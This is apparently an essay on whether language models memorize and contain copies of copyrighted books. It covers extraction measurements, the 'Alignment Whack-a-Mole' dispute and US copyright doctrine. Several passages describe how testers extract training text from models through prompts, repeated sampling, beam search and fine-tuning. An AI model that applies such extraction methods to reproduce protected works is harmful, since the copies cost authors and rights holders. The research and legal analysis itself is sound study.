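*Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but its probabilities overlap almost completely with those of the newer book. Only one passage exceeded the threshold of 10^-24. This result helps check the method, which would be of little use if every book in the training data passed.

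These results also support the 0.1% threshold in the 200-book study. A passage that just reaches 0.1% is 10^18 times more probable than the highest of the four thresholds and about a hundred times more probable than the 50-token cutoff for Wikipedia, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it. If anything, 0.1% is so cautious that it leaves out much memorized text.

Unlike the Wikipedia thresholds, the book thresholds have no guaranteed false-positive rate, because each is the highest score in a single control book. Removing quotations from the control book can only lower the threshold, which increases the share of the older book that counts as memorized. A careless or partisan tester could inflate the result by removing too much. Cooper and colleagues removed only text that they had traced on the web to a source older than the training cutoff. The shares also fall only modestly when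 the threshold rises 100,000-fold, so the conclusion for the first three books doesn't depend on its exact value.

Some books have no good control. Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so a tester can't compare his Sherlock Holmes stories with a new one and would have to use other mysteries or general English prose, and disclose that. A loose comparison weakens a claim about a few borderline passages, but it hardly matters when a model produces hundreds of pages of *1984* from one sentence.

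A passage can be above these thresholds even if nobody will ever see it. At a probability of 10^-21, a tester would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting the passage. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore now call a passage extractable only if a tester could also get it within a realistic number of tries. A much smaller part of *The Da Vinci Code* meets that standard.

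### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

All three premises are at issue in a dispute about evidence that could soon reach the courts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books after additional training on other texts. The team, which includes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, concluded that the models' weights store copies of the books. In September, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) replied that the measurement behind the 85–90% figure is invalid. Cooper had raised some concerns privately in March and went public after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

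The disputed figure is a coverage score, but it differs from the one in the 200-book study. Liu and colleagues divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a plot summary of each, about half as long as the excerpt. They gave the summary to the model under test and had it write the passage 100 times. Any run of five or more words that also appeared somewhere in the book counted as a match, unless the run was already in the summary. The score is the share of the book's words that fall inside a match.

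Cooper first objects that five words are too few. Researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they attribute it to memorization. A five-word match can be a phrase like "two cups on the table", which any competent writer of English might produce. The test also gives such phrases many chances to appear, because a book with 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, roughly a hundred times as much text as the book itself. A phrase that appears once in the outputs then counts everywhere it occurs in the book. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no output contained a run of more than 20 words from the excerpt it was meant to reproduce.

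The next objection is that the summaries can contain the book's wording. GPT-4o was told to describe the events in their original order and to mention the characters, and its summaries often include exact phrases from the book. Liu and colleagues remove a match only where five consecutive words of it also appear in the summary. Cooper gives an invented example in which a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk "down to the marsh". A model that then writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" may match eight words of the book by recombining words from the summary, which is a milder form of repeating text it was given.

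The right controls would measure both problems. Cooper wanted to see the whole procedure run on books published after the models' training data ended, which the paper didn't do. In one of the paper's experiments, the additional training used synthetic stories instead of real books, and the paper described the result as near-zero extraction. But GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that experiment was 19.4%. Cooper points out that this score can't be treated as negligible in a control if it would count as extracting a fifth of a novel in the main results.

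A revised version of the paper adds some of the missing evidence. Liu and colleagues took outputs that models wrote from summaries of one book and scored them against an unrelated book. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% and 48.5% in the two main experiments. They also checked whether models reproduced longer runs of text when the summary had more in common with the excerpt, and found almost no correlation across 73,170 pairs of excerpts and models.

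The revised paper does not cite Cooper's note, and its authors do not appear to have published a separate reply. Their new tests answer part of the criticism. The 11.1% figure measures how often five-word matches arise from ordinary English, and it is well below the main results, though far from zero. It doesn't measure leakage, because a summary of one novel can't reveal the wording of another. The correlation test addresses leakage, but it uses the longest match for each excerpt, while Cooper is worried about the short ones. The summaries contain on average 57% of the names in an excerpt, which is enough to help a model assemble a five-word phrase. Measuring how much of the coverage comes from chance and leakage together would require a test on books that the models never saw, and the revised version still doesn't have one.

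The claim that these models can reproduce 85–90% of a book remains unproven. Even if every match were genuine, the result would be scattered fragments, and someone would need the book to pick them out and put them in order. The reported agreement between the three models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies largely on the same coverage score, and phrases that are easy to guess from a summary would be easy for all three models to guess.

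Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. DeepSeek V3.1 produced more than 400 consecutive words from Joan Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, and the longest run in the paper's main experiments exceeds 460 words. The models had memorized those passages, since a plot summary of a few hundred words can't supply that much exact wording and the matches are too long to be coincidental.

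In the paper, the models often reproduced text from a different part of the book than the summary described. These cases made up 39.9% of the runs longer than 20 words from GPT-4o, 21.1% from Gemini and 14.3% from DeepSeek. They are more direct evidence against leakage than the new controls, because a summary of one scene is unlikely to leak the exact words of another. Twenty words is below the usual minimum, but these cases suggest that at least some of the medium-length matches are real too.

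### The objection that weights store nothing

Some companies and scholars argue that a model can produce even a long, well-tested passage without storing it. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". OpenAI said that a model consists of large strings of numbers. Google told the Office much the same.

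One version of the objection is that a model, unlike a database, doesn't keep each record in a place where a program can look it up. Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, criticises regulators for reasoning about privacy as if models did. Models do differ from databases in this way, and Lemley and Cooper agree.

A model may not have a separate part that holds a memorized page. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in a controlled setting that when a model memorizes natural-sounding text, that text becomes entangled with the model's general language ability, which makes it hard to remove afterwards. But how a model arranges information is a separate question from whether it contains the information. A ZIP file contains every sentence of the text it compresses, even though it replaces repeated phrases with references to earlier text and the bits for one sentence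 may mean nothing on their own.

Aline Larroyed takes the objection further in *The Fallacy of the File* (2025). As Lemley and Cooper describe the paper, Larroyed argues that "memorisation" is a metaphor, that models do not work like file storage, and that memorization is therefore irrelevant to copyright. They reply that the word is also a technical term for something researchers can measure, even if its everyday sense fits badly. They add that lawyers also use "fair use" and "copy" in technical senses, and keep using them even though outsiders misunderstand them.

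### Compression, lossless and lossy

A similar argument concerns compression, or storing information in less space. Lossless compression allows exact recovery, as with a ZIP file. Lossy compression throws away some detail to save more space, as with an MP3 recording or a JPEG photograph.

Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, used this language in 2022 when he said that his company had squeezed 100 terabytes of images into a file of two to four gigabytes. A year later, the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a "blurry JPEG" of the web. A model does keep the general shape of its training data and lose most of the detail, but Chiang's comparison suggests that the blur is even. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that some parts of the picture are much sharper than others. Compression of a passage is lossless if the model has memorized it exactly, and nearly lossless if the match is nearly exact.

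In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier* (2026), the law professor Matthew Sag objects to describing models in terms of compression. On Lemley and Cooper's account, Sag accepts that models memorize some works and that this matters to copyright, but thinks "compression" is misleading because people associate it with things like MP3 files. Lemley and Cooper concede that training a model is not like making an MP3, but they say Sag's objection applies only to the everyday analogy and not to the technical claim. On this account, the two sides disagree more about which words are safe to use in court than about the facts. Sag's caution seems reasonable, since a judge who hears that a model is "compressed" training data could easily conclude that all of the data is recoverable.

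In information theory, the link between prediction and compression is exact. If a model gives a text the probability P, someone who has the model needs about −log2(P) further bits to specify that text. A passage with a probability of one half takes one bit, and a passage that the model is nearly certain to produce takes almost none.

The measurements can also be expressed as the number of bits needed to specify a passage. Without a model, specifying 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 750 bits. The thresholds for the four book pairs correspond to between 70 and 90 bits, so even with a model, specifying any passage in a new book takes at least roughly that much extra information. The most predictable passages take hundreds of bits fewer than they would without a model because the model has learned English, the genre and perhaps the author's habits. A passage at the 0.1% threshold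 takes only about 10 bits.

A language model's ability to compress text is therefore poor evidence that it contains a particular book, since it also compresses books it has never seen. Lemley and Cooper likewise note that a model that predicts well can encode familiar kinds of text efficiently on average, but that this doesn't make every training text recoverable. The evidence for memorization is the gap between the 10 bits needed for one passage and the 70 or more needed for comparable unseen text, which is due to training on the passage.

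### The brain-scan analogy

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of the objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*. They accept that a trained model encodes information about its training data, but deny that a successful extraction shows that the model holds a copy.

Haviv and colleagues compare extraction with experiments in which researchers reconstruct a picture from a scan of the brain of someone looking at it. The scan contains information about the picture, but to produce a recognisable image the researchers use a second system, trained on many natural images, to fill in what the scan leaves unclear. Nobody would conclude from this that the person's brain contains a copy of the picture. Haviv and colleagues think extraction is similar because the tester brings knowledge and intent to it. For example, researchers extracted passages of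 *The Great Gatsby* by supplying other passages from the book.

Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction has no second system like the separate software that produces the picture in the brain experiments. The model under test produces the text itself. The prompt affects whether a memorized passage comes out, but the passage does not come from the prompt.

The matched comparison strengthens this reply. If the output came from the tester's knowledge, 50 tokens from a new book should bring out the next 50 about as well as 50 tokens from an old one. In the experiments with *The Da Vinci Code* and *The Hunger Games*, the tester supplied the same kind of information for both books in each pair, but the results were very different. The amount of information supplied also matters. For the first Harry Potter book, the researchers supplied the opening characters and the chapter headings, and the model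 returned about 300 pages. A general search procedure containing no information about the book could not have filled in the rest.

Haviv and colleagues have other examples that this reply does not answer. They say a PDF file counts as a copy of a book because ordinary software reliably opens it. An encrypted PDF holds the same information, but if nobody has the key, it is arguably not a copy. They also mention a deleted file that an expert might still recover from a hard drive with special techniques and some prior knowledge. In the encrypted PDF and the deleted file, the information is present but hard to extract. These two examples therefore concern the legal meaning of "copy", which Haviv and colleagues want courts to judge by outputs. They do not undermine the inference from output to weights.

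That distinction also helps with passages whose probability is 10^-20. The matched comparison indicates that training left a trace of the passage in the weights. But someone who wants the exact words would still need about 66 bits from elsewhere, or an infeasible 10^20 or so attempts. Such a passage resembles the encrypted file much more than the PDF. Haviv and colleagues do not rule out that a model could contain a copy. They mention the nearest-neighbour algorithm, a simple classification method that stores the training data itself as its parameters.

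### Why a model cannot hold everything

Weights can store text, but they don't have room for all the text a model is trained on, as a rough calculation for OLMo 2 32B shows. The model has about 32 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, a common format, that makes 512 billion bits. Liu and colleagues report that one collection of web text used to train OLMo 2 contains 3.71 trillion tokens, or about seven tokens for every bit.

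512 billion bits ÷ 3.71 trillion tokens ≈ 0.14 bits per token

The model therefore has about one bit for every seven tokens. One bit can distinguish between only two possibilities, far too few to record which seven tokens came next in ordinary prose. The space available for storing text is even smaller, because the weights also have to encode grammar, facts and everything else the model can do.

The real limit is probably lower. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues estimated that models can store 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, OLMo 2 32B could hold about 115 billion bits, or one bit for every 32 tokens. This figure is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from small models. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, since the first calculation already counts every bit the weights physically have.

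Mostaque's numbers give the same result for images. Four gigabytes divided among two billion pictures is two bytes each, less than a single pixel usually takes in an uncompressed colour photograph. As with books, the average is a poor guide to any one picture, and Stable Diffusion still retained the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz.

The weights have plenty of room for individual books. *The Great Gatsby* takes up about 2.2 million bits as a plain text file. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, OLMo 2 32B could hold some 53,000 books of that length without any compression, if it stored nothing else. A company can therefore show by arithmetic that its model does not contain all of its training data, but not that it lacks a particular novel.

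## What US law calls a copy, tested on gardens, video games and word processors

A model's weights can store a novel, and researchers can test whether a particular model has memorized a particular novel. If it has, whether the model is a copy of the novel depends on two sections of the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 106 lists what only a copyright owner may do or authorize, starting with reproducing the work "in copies". Section 101 defines the Act's terms.

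### The definition, phrase by phrase

Under section 101, copies are "material objects, other than phonorecords, in which a work is fixed". Phonorecords are objects that hold recorded sound, such as CDs. The work can be fixed by any method "now known or later developed", but people must be able to perceive, reproduce or communicate it from the object, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device".

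A copy must be a material object, so the image of a film on a cinema screen and data travelling along a wire don't count. Computer storage does, although strictly the copy is the disk rather than the file. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, someone transfers the film *Barbie* from a Blu-ray disc to a solid-state drive. The drive is now a copy of *Barbie*, and it can also be a copy of *Oppenheimer*, a song and a computer program. Calling a model a copy of a novel is therefore shorthand for saying that each drive holding the model's weights would be a copy, whatever else is on it.

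In *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a perforated piano roll was not a copy of the song it played, because it was part of a machine and nobody could read it like sheet music. Congress brought piano rolls under copyright the next year, and the 1976 definition of a copy covers anything that a machine can play or display. Cooper and Grimmelmann apply this definition to model weights. Although nobody can read the bytes of a PDF file, a drive that holds the PDF of a novel is plainly a copy. Weights can likewise be a copy, even though a printout of a large model would fill a decent-sized research library and no reader would find a sentence of a novel in it.

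They also point to the phrase "later developed". The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 CE buried a library of papyrus scrolls that are too fragile to unroll. Scholars have recently begun to read them with X-ray scans and machine learning. The scrolls held their texts all along, although for centuries nobody could prove it. On this reading of the phrase, a model may already be a copy of a text that no current technique can extract.

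Under the official text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, a work is "fixed" when its embodiment in a copy is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". Lemley and Cooper conclude from these definitions that a computer must at least store the work, and that the potential to generate it is not enough. Most of the difficulty with language models is in distinguishing storage from that potential.

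### A definition that no pirated copy could meet

The definition of "fixed" contains one more phrase. The embodiment has to be "by or under the authority of the author". Lemley and Cooper show what happens if a judge takes this literally:

1. Under section 106, a person infringes by reproducing a work in copies.
2. Under section 101, an object is a copy only if the work is fixed in it.
3. A work is fixed only if the author made or authorised the embodiment.
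4. A pirate has no authority from the author, so the pirate's disk does not fix the work. It is not a copy, and the pirate has not infringed.

On this reading, only copies the author approved could infringe, but approved copies presumably don't infringe. There is also a smaller circularity, since the definition of "copies" relies on "fixed" and the definition of "fixed" relies on "copy".

The problem arises because Congress used the same terms to decide both which works get copyright and which objects infringe. The phrase makes sense for the first purpose, since a singer has not yet fixed an improvised song if a stranger secretly records it, but it gives an absurd result for the second. Courts have always ignored the phrase, or perhaps never noticed it. Lemley and Cooper found only two earlier scholars who had remarked on the wording, both in footnotes.

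They conclude that judges cannot settle a model's status from the plain meaning of the Act and may have to consider policy, logic and the purpose of copyright. The circularity only modestly supports that conclusion, because a judge can leave out the faulty phrase and apply the rest, as courts do in piracy cases. Lemley and Cooper themselves call the problem tangential and rely on the remaining words. The phrase "sufficiently permanent or stable" creates more serious uncertainty, because it is hard to apply to a machine that produces a text only some of the time.

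### Momentary copies

Federal appeals courts have disagreed about how long an embodiment must last. Each court, or circuit, binds only the trial courts in its region, so the answer can depend on where a plaintiff sues.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took a broad view in *MAI Systems Corp. v. Peak Computer* (1993). Peak repaired other companies' computers. When its technicians switched on a computer, it loaded MAI's software into working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The court held that this was a fixed copy because the software stayed there long enough for a technician to view it and diagnose faults. Lemley and Cooper object that the court ignored the Act's history. A House committee had explained in 1976 that fixation would not include works "captured momentarily in the 'memory' of a computer".

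Two other circuits have been stricter about what counts as a copy. The Fourth Circuit's decision in *CoStar v. LoopNet* (2004) concerned photographs that users posted to a property website. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), decided by the Second Circuit, which covers New York, a cable company buffered television programmes one small piece at a time and kept no piece for more than 1.2 seconds. Lemley and Cooper read both decisions as holding that a few seconds of buffering does not make a copy, even if that is long enough for someone to perceive the work. The circuits' rulings can be partly reconciled, because software that stays in memory until the computer is turned off lasts much longer than 1.2 seconds.

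A file of weights can sit on a disk for years. If a novel is in the weights, a developer cannot escape by arguing that it is there only for a moment. The rulings matter more if the novel comes into being only when the model generates it. The text then passes through working memory on its way to the user, and Lemley and Cooper think that this process fixes nothing in the model. The finished output is a new copy, for which someone may be liable. A California court that followed *MAI* might also count text held in memory for several minutes, but this too would be a copy of the output and not a copy in the weights. (Lemley and Cooper later suggest stretching the buffer rulings to cover weights, which would require a change in the law.)

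### The argument that weights can be copies

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) applies the statutory phrases directly to models. Like Cooper and Grimmelmann, the Office infers from outputs such as the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz that some models' weights contain training examples.

The Office then applies the statutory conditions. Weights are fixed because they do not change unless someone trains the model further. People can perceive the memorized work with the aid of a machine because software can generate and display it. The mathematical form makes no difference, since a JPEG file also stores a picture as numbers that describe waves of different frequencies. The Office sees "a strong argument" that anyone who copies such weights reproduces the memorized works, including a company that had no part in the training.

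The Office applied this argument only to models that have retained substantial protectable expression from the work in question. The document's standing is uncertain. The Office issued it as a "pre-publication version", and Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* (2025) notes that the administration removed the head of the Office the day after the document's release.

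Cooper and Grimmelmann had already reached a similar conclusion. They argue that an object is legally a copy of a work if someone can reconstruct enough of the work from it, so a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. They take no position on whether such copies infringe. They think fair use is a better way to excuse a model than denying that it is a copy.

Cooper and Grimmelmann consider two objections to calling a model a copy. The first is that a JPEG has a standard decoding procedure that is efficient and unambiguous and needs no further information from the user. A model has no index of the works it has memorized, and even someone who knows that a work is there may not know which prompt will produce it. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this difference but find nothing in the definition of a copy that depends on it. The second objection is based on section 503, which lets courts impound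 infringing copies and also "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles for making them. A developer could argue that a model is like a mold, a tool for making copies rather than a copy itself. They reply that photographic negatives are on the same list, and no court would let someone sell negatives of another person's photograph on the ground that they aren't prints.

Lemley and Cooper's complaint that the Office cited no case is only partly fair. The Office cites the statute but no decision when it declares weights to be fixed, but it discusses two rulings on the following pages, and one of them helps its argument. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a federal judge in California in 2024 refused to dismiss a claim against a company that had downloaded an image model trained by others. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) quotes the judge's view that a model might contain works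 as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" and that this was no obstacle to the claim at that stage. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a claim assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that any model contains a copy, and Lemley and Cooper are right that the Office had no decision to cite for that.

The Office's reasoning also has a gap, because unchanging numbers show that the weights are stable, while the Act requires a stable embodiment of the work. The Office does not address how reliably a model must produce the work. Cooper and Grimmelmann do, and they conclude that randomness by itself has no necessary legal consequence. A model can be a copy even if a prompt produces the text only some of the time, although courts may have to decide how often is enough.

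Cooper has therefore taken two different positions. In the essay with Grimmelmann, Cooper argues that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. In the article with Lemley, Cooper argues that memorization is necessary for a model to be a copy but may not be sufficient, because information latent in a system is not the same as a copy that persists there. To find out where a court might draw the line, Lemley and Cooper examine older things whose output varies or whose stored form looks nothing like the work.

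### A compiled program and a garden

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The two look nothing alike, yet the law treats object code as a copy of the program. The computer stores a complete set of instructions, and the user adds only the command to run them. Lemley and Cooper think this treatment works because the relationship is predictable, with the same compiler producing the same object code from the same source code. A music file saved with lossy compression is also predictable, since it plays back the same imperfect recording every time.

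In 1978, a national commission on new technology and copyright dismissed the idea that a computer might generate new content by itself as "too speculative to require serious consideration". In 1986, the law professor Pamela Samuelson pointed out that some programs already did so.

The comparison holds well for the first Harry Potter book and Llama 3.1 70B. The model contains something like a set of instructions, and the same short prompt produces essentially the same book each time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call this a copy, or at least a near-perfect blueprint for making one. Unlike a programmer who compiles a program to preserve what it does, Meta did not need the model to reproduce the book, but the definition of a copy does not include purpose.

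A garden is much less predictable. The Seventh Circuit's *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) concerned *Wildflower Works*, large ovals of wildflowers that the artist Chapman Kelley had planted in a Chicago park. After the park district altered the work, Kelley sued under a federal law that lets artists object to changes to their paintings and sculptures. That law protects only works that meet the ordinary conditions of copyright, including fixation.

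The court held that the garden did not meet them. In a passage reproduced by the Copyright Litigation Blog (2011), the judges called a garden "simply too changeable" to give courts a baseline for deciding what the work is and whether someone has copied it. They asked whether fixation would have happened at planting, when the first blossoms appeared, or in full bloom. Soil and plants hold the arrangement, but weather, time and the gardener keep changing it.

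Lemley and Cooper think the decision goes too far. The starting conditions and the gardener's care shape most of what grows, and people draw plans for gardens because they expect they can carry them out. Lemley and Cooper add that the case was about whether Kelley had a copyright, not whether anyone had infringed one, but that the same definition of "fixed" presumably applies to both questions.

*Kelley* is a weak guide to language models, and the differences mostly help plaintiffs. Unlike plants, a model's weights stay the same after training, and only its output varies. A judge could therefore clearly identify the end of training as the moment a memorized book became fixed in the model. The court's worry about a baseline does carry over to some extent, because if a passage appears once among a thousand different outputs, it is hard to say which of them represents what the model holds.

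### Arcade games, new levels and generated planets

In the early 1980s, companies that sold imitations of arcade games argued that there was nothing fixed to copy, because the images on the screen depended on what the player did and no finished sequence of them existed in the machine. Three appeals courts rejected this argument. In *Stern Electronics v. Kaufman* (1982), the Second Circuit found that many of the sights and sounds, and their order, stayed the same however anyone played. In *Midway v. Artic* (1983), the Seventh Circuit added that a player can only choose among the limited number of sequences the game allows.

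An arcade machine stores a program, pictures and sounds, and the player adds a series of moves. Under the video game decisions, a work can be fixed even if no two players see quite the same thing, as long as a substantial part of it recurs. A book that a model reproduces nearly word for word every time easily meets that standard, but a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts does not. Lemley and Cooper also stress that a game is more tightly bounded than a model. Players can combine the stored pictures in new ways, but they can't visit a place that isn't in the game or do something its rules forbid.

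*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) concerned new levels that players had built for the video game *Duke Nukem 3D*. The game consisted of an engine, a library of artwork and a set of map files, which specified what the engine should show and where. A company called Micro Star collected the players' levels and sold them as *Nuke It*. Patent Arcade's *Micro Star v. Formgen* explains that Micro Star argued its map files could not infringe because they held only instructions and none of the game's artwork. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, treating the files as a concrete and permanent form of the new levels because they described in exact detail what would appear on the screen.

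This helps a plaintiff who argues that a model is a copy. If a file of instructions can infringe without containing any pictures, model weights can infringe without containing a readable sentence. The case against a model is arguably stronger, because a map file is useless without the original game's artwork, while a model needs only general-purpose software that contains nothing from the book. The comparison is limited, though, because a map file always produces the same level and a model may produce different text each time.

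Lemley and Cooper resist the comparison for another reason. They say that when someone plays a game, the infringing thing is the output on the screen, which copies pictures the game already stores in fixed form, and nobody has to ask whether the new level was inside the game beforehand. That is true of the original game but does not describe Micro Star's product well, because Micro Star sold files that the court found infringing. The decision concerns derivative works rather than copies, and the Act does not expressly require derivative works to be fixed. But the Ninth Circuit still required a concrete or permanent form, which is close to the question about weights.

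*No Man's Sky* is a space exploration game that generates its planets as players reach them. The game stores an algorithm and the base content it works on, and the player contributes only the choice of where to go. Nobody has litigated whether such planets are fixed in the game, but Lemley and Cooper expect a court to say they are not, because each planet comes into existence when the player arrives.

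That seems right if chance plays a real part in making the planet. It is less obvious if the game calculates each planet from a fixed starting number, so that everyone who travels to the same coordinates finds the same planet. The coordinates then work much like a file name, and whether the planet was "in" the game depends on whether storing something means keeping the finished thing or keeping a reliable way to make it.

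In either case, the planets are a good comparison only for a model's new text. An unvisited planet is not a reproduction of an earlier one, whereas a memorized novel existed before the model did, and training on its sentences changed the weights so that the model would output them. A judge could accept that undiscovered planets are not fixed in *No Man's Sky* and still find that a memorized novel is fixed in a model.

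### Microsoft Word and the digits of pi

Microsoft Word can produce any text, including all seven Harry Potter books. It stores letters, punctuation and tools for checking spelling and grammar, none of which anyone can own as a literary work. The user adds the rest. Lemley and Cooper think it would be nonsensical to say that Word contains every book someone could type with it.

The same view would have strange results for authors. Samuelson observed in 1986 that a programmer could put the whole English language into a program that writes prose. If the programmer owned everything the program could produce, the programmer could claim anything that anyone might write with it. Lemley and Cooper note that the same definition of fixation applies to both ownership and infringement. If Word contained every possible novel, Microsoft would be infringing all the old ones and could claim the new ones.

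The economist Tyler Cowen used a similar idea to mock the *New York Times* for suing OpenAI. He said that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough, convert the length to binary and translate it into English, you can find today's lead article in it. On this view, the newspaper's lawyers put the articles into ChatGPT through their prompts. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that all the information is in the instructions for measuring the toothpick, just as it is all in the prompt when a chatbot repeats what the user has typed.

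Lemley and Cooper mention the digits of pi, which go on forever and may contain *Hamlet* in some numerical code. This would not make pi a copy of the play, because the directions for finding the play would be about as long as the play itself. *Hamlet* has roughly 180,000 characters, or 360,000 digits at two digits per character. If the digits of pi behave like random ones, a given string of that length should first appear at around position 10^360,000, and writing down that position takes about 360,000 digits.

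Word, the toothpick and pi are fair comparisons for a model that has not memorized the book. As far as current tests can show, anyone who wanted the exact text of *Sandman Slim* from Llama 3.1 70B would have to supply much of the information themselves. The comparisons fail for the first Harry Potter book, because Llama can produce 300 pages of it from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" and Word cannot.

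### How much goes in and how much comes out

The Word example leads Lemley and Cooper to ask what information someone has to put in to get a work out, a question that connects their comparisons. A name or an address is enough to retrieve an ordinary file, but to get *Hamlet* out of Word, the user has to type in the whole text.

This is a better guide than determinism, which Lemley and Cooper also rely on. A model with greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, even if the answer is a poem that nobody has written before. If repeatability were enough, the weights would contain a fixed copy of that poem and of every other possible answer. Randomness doesn't show that a work is absent, either. A jukebox that ignores its buttons and picks one of its hundred records at random still contains all hundred, even though it plays each one only once in a hundred plays on average.

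The amount of input can also be estimated, again as the number of bits needed to specify a passage. The table gives estimates for an invented novel of 100,000 tokens, divided into 2,000 passages of 50 tokens each. The second row uses the inputs from the Harry Potter experiment.

| Where the novel is to come from | What someone must supply | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| A file on a disk | The file name | A few hundred |
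| A model that has memorized it as strongly as Llama 3.1 70B did Harry Potter | The opening characters and the chapter headings | 2,000 |
| A model that gives each passage a probability of 0.1% | The right choice among about 1,000 outputs, 2,000 times over | 20,000 |
| A model that never saw it | At least 70 bits for each passage | More than 140,000 |
| Microsoft Word | Every word | 1.5 million |

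The figures are rough, but their order is clear. A strongly memorized novel should be grouped with the file on the disk. The novel in the third row is harder to classify. To reproduce it, someone would have to supply 20,000 bits, about as much information as a page or two of plain text. The model would supply the rest, so by this measure the weights hold nearly all of the book.

Lemley and Cooper nevertheless doubt that the law would find a copy in such a case, because a small amount of missing information can take a great deal of work to replace. Each additional missing bit doubles the average number of attempts needed to produce a passage, so 10 bits take about a thousand attempts and 20 bits about a million. Someone drawing outputs at random would need around two million attempts to get the whole novel in the third row, and would have to check each passage against the real book before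 going on to the next. A judge would probably call the model a copy if the question were how much of the novel was in the weights, but might not if it were how hard the novel was to get out.

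## The authors' test: how easily the work can be extracted

A model may have memorized most of a novel but need thousands of attempts to reproduce it. Lemley and Cooper think US courts applying current law will most likely treat a model as containing a copy of a work if, and only if, someone can extract the work "with relatively little effort". They call this a functional answer, but they would prefer a different rule.

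The prediction is that a model is a copy of a text if the text can be easily extracted from it, and otherwise is not, even if the model has demonstrably memorized the text. The claim about text that is hard to extract is much more doubtful.

### The argument step by step

Lemley and Cooper develop their reasoning through comparisons with programs, games and gardens. Put in order, it has six steps:

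1. A model is a copy of a work only if the work is fixed in it, which means embodied stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it for more than a transitory time.
2. The mere ability to generate a work is not enough. Microsoft Word can produce any novel, but no novel is fixed in it.
3. The stored form need not resemble the work. Compiled code looks nothing like the program a person wrote, but it reliably does what that program specifies.
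4. If a short prompt reliably brings out a book, the model's weights hold something equivalent to stored instructions for producing that book.
5. If the book comes out only as one result among thousands, the weights hold no more than its ingredients. The book comes into being when the model generates it, and generating a text on the fly does not fix it in the model.
6. A model therefore contains copies of the works that are easy to extract, and of no others.

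The first three steps rest on the statute and the older cases. Step 4 follows from them fairly naturally. Step 5 has less support, because it depends on a condition that is not in the Copyright Act's definition of a copy. The Act's test is whether people "can" perceive or reproduce the work from the object. Lemley and Cooper say that a work could be fixed in weights if people can "reliably" do so.

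In January 2026, The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* reported that Lemley was unsure whether a model "contains" a book or holds instructions for creating a copy on the fly. Lemley and Cooper's later article makes that distinction less important, because it counts instructions as a copy if they work easily enough.

### Easy, rare and failed extraction

Lemley and Cooper see the clearest copies in Llama 3.1 70B, which reproduces the first Harry Potter book and *1984* from a few opening words. They did not see as much memorization of either book in Meta's earlier Llama 1 65B or Llama 2 70B, so the finding does not apply to Meta's models in general.

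They treat less strongly memorized works the same way, including those that take several attempts to extract and those that yield only isolated fragments. They also do this for text that random sampling produces only once in a thousand attempts, if a deterministic method can retrieve it with one prompt.

Some other works can't be extracted with deterministic methods, so a tester has to run prompts hundreds or thousands of times. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the model has memorized such a work in the technical sense but probably does not contain a copy of it in the legal sense. They don't name a book as an example, so it is hard to tell how many works this conclusion would affect.

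*Sandman Slim* is an example of the remaining case, in which thousands or tens of thousands of attempts produce no significant part of the book. Lemley and Cooper see no copy there "in any meaningful legal sense", at least as far as current methods can show. But if 10,000 attempts with one prompt all fail, a tester can be 95% confident only that the probability of success is below about 0.03%, and the matched comparison can detect memorization at far smaller probabilities. Repeated failure is good evidence that a book is hard to extract, which is what the functional test requires, but weaker evidence that the model has not memorized it.

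### From one passage to a whole book

For a single passage, the number of attempts follows from its extraction probability. If p is the chance of success on each attempt, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Probability per attempt | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.003% | about 100,000 |

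Random sampling is very unlikely to reproduce a whole book, because small chances of error accumulate. Lemley and Cooper report extraction probabilities above 95% per 50 tokens throughout the first Harry Potter book and *1984*. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 2,000 passages of that length. If each has a probability of 95%, the chance that one run of random sampling reproduces the entire novel word for word is 0.95^2000, or about 3 in 10^45. Beam search, however, returned nearly all of the Harry Potter book in a single run.

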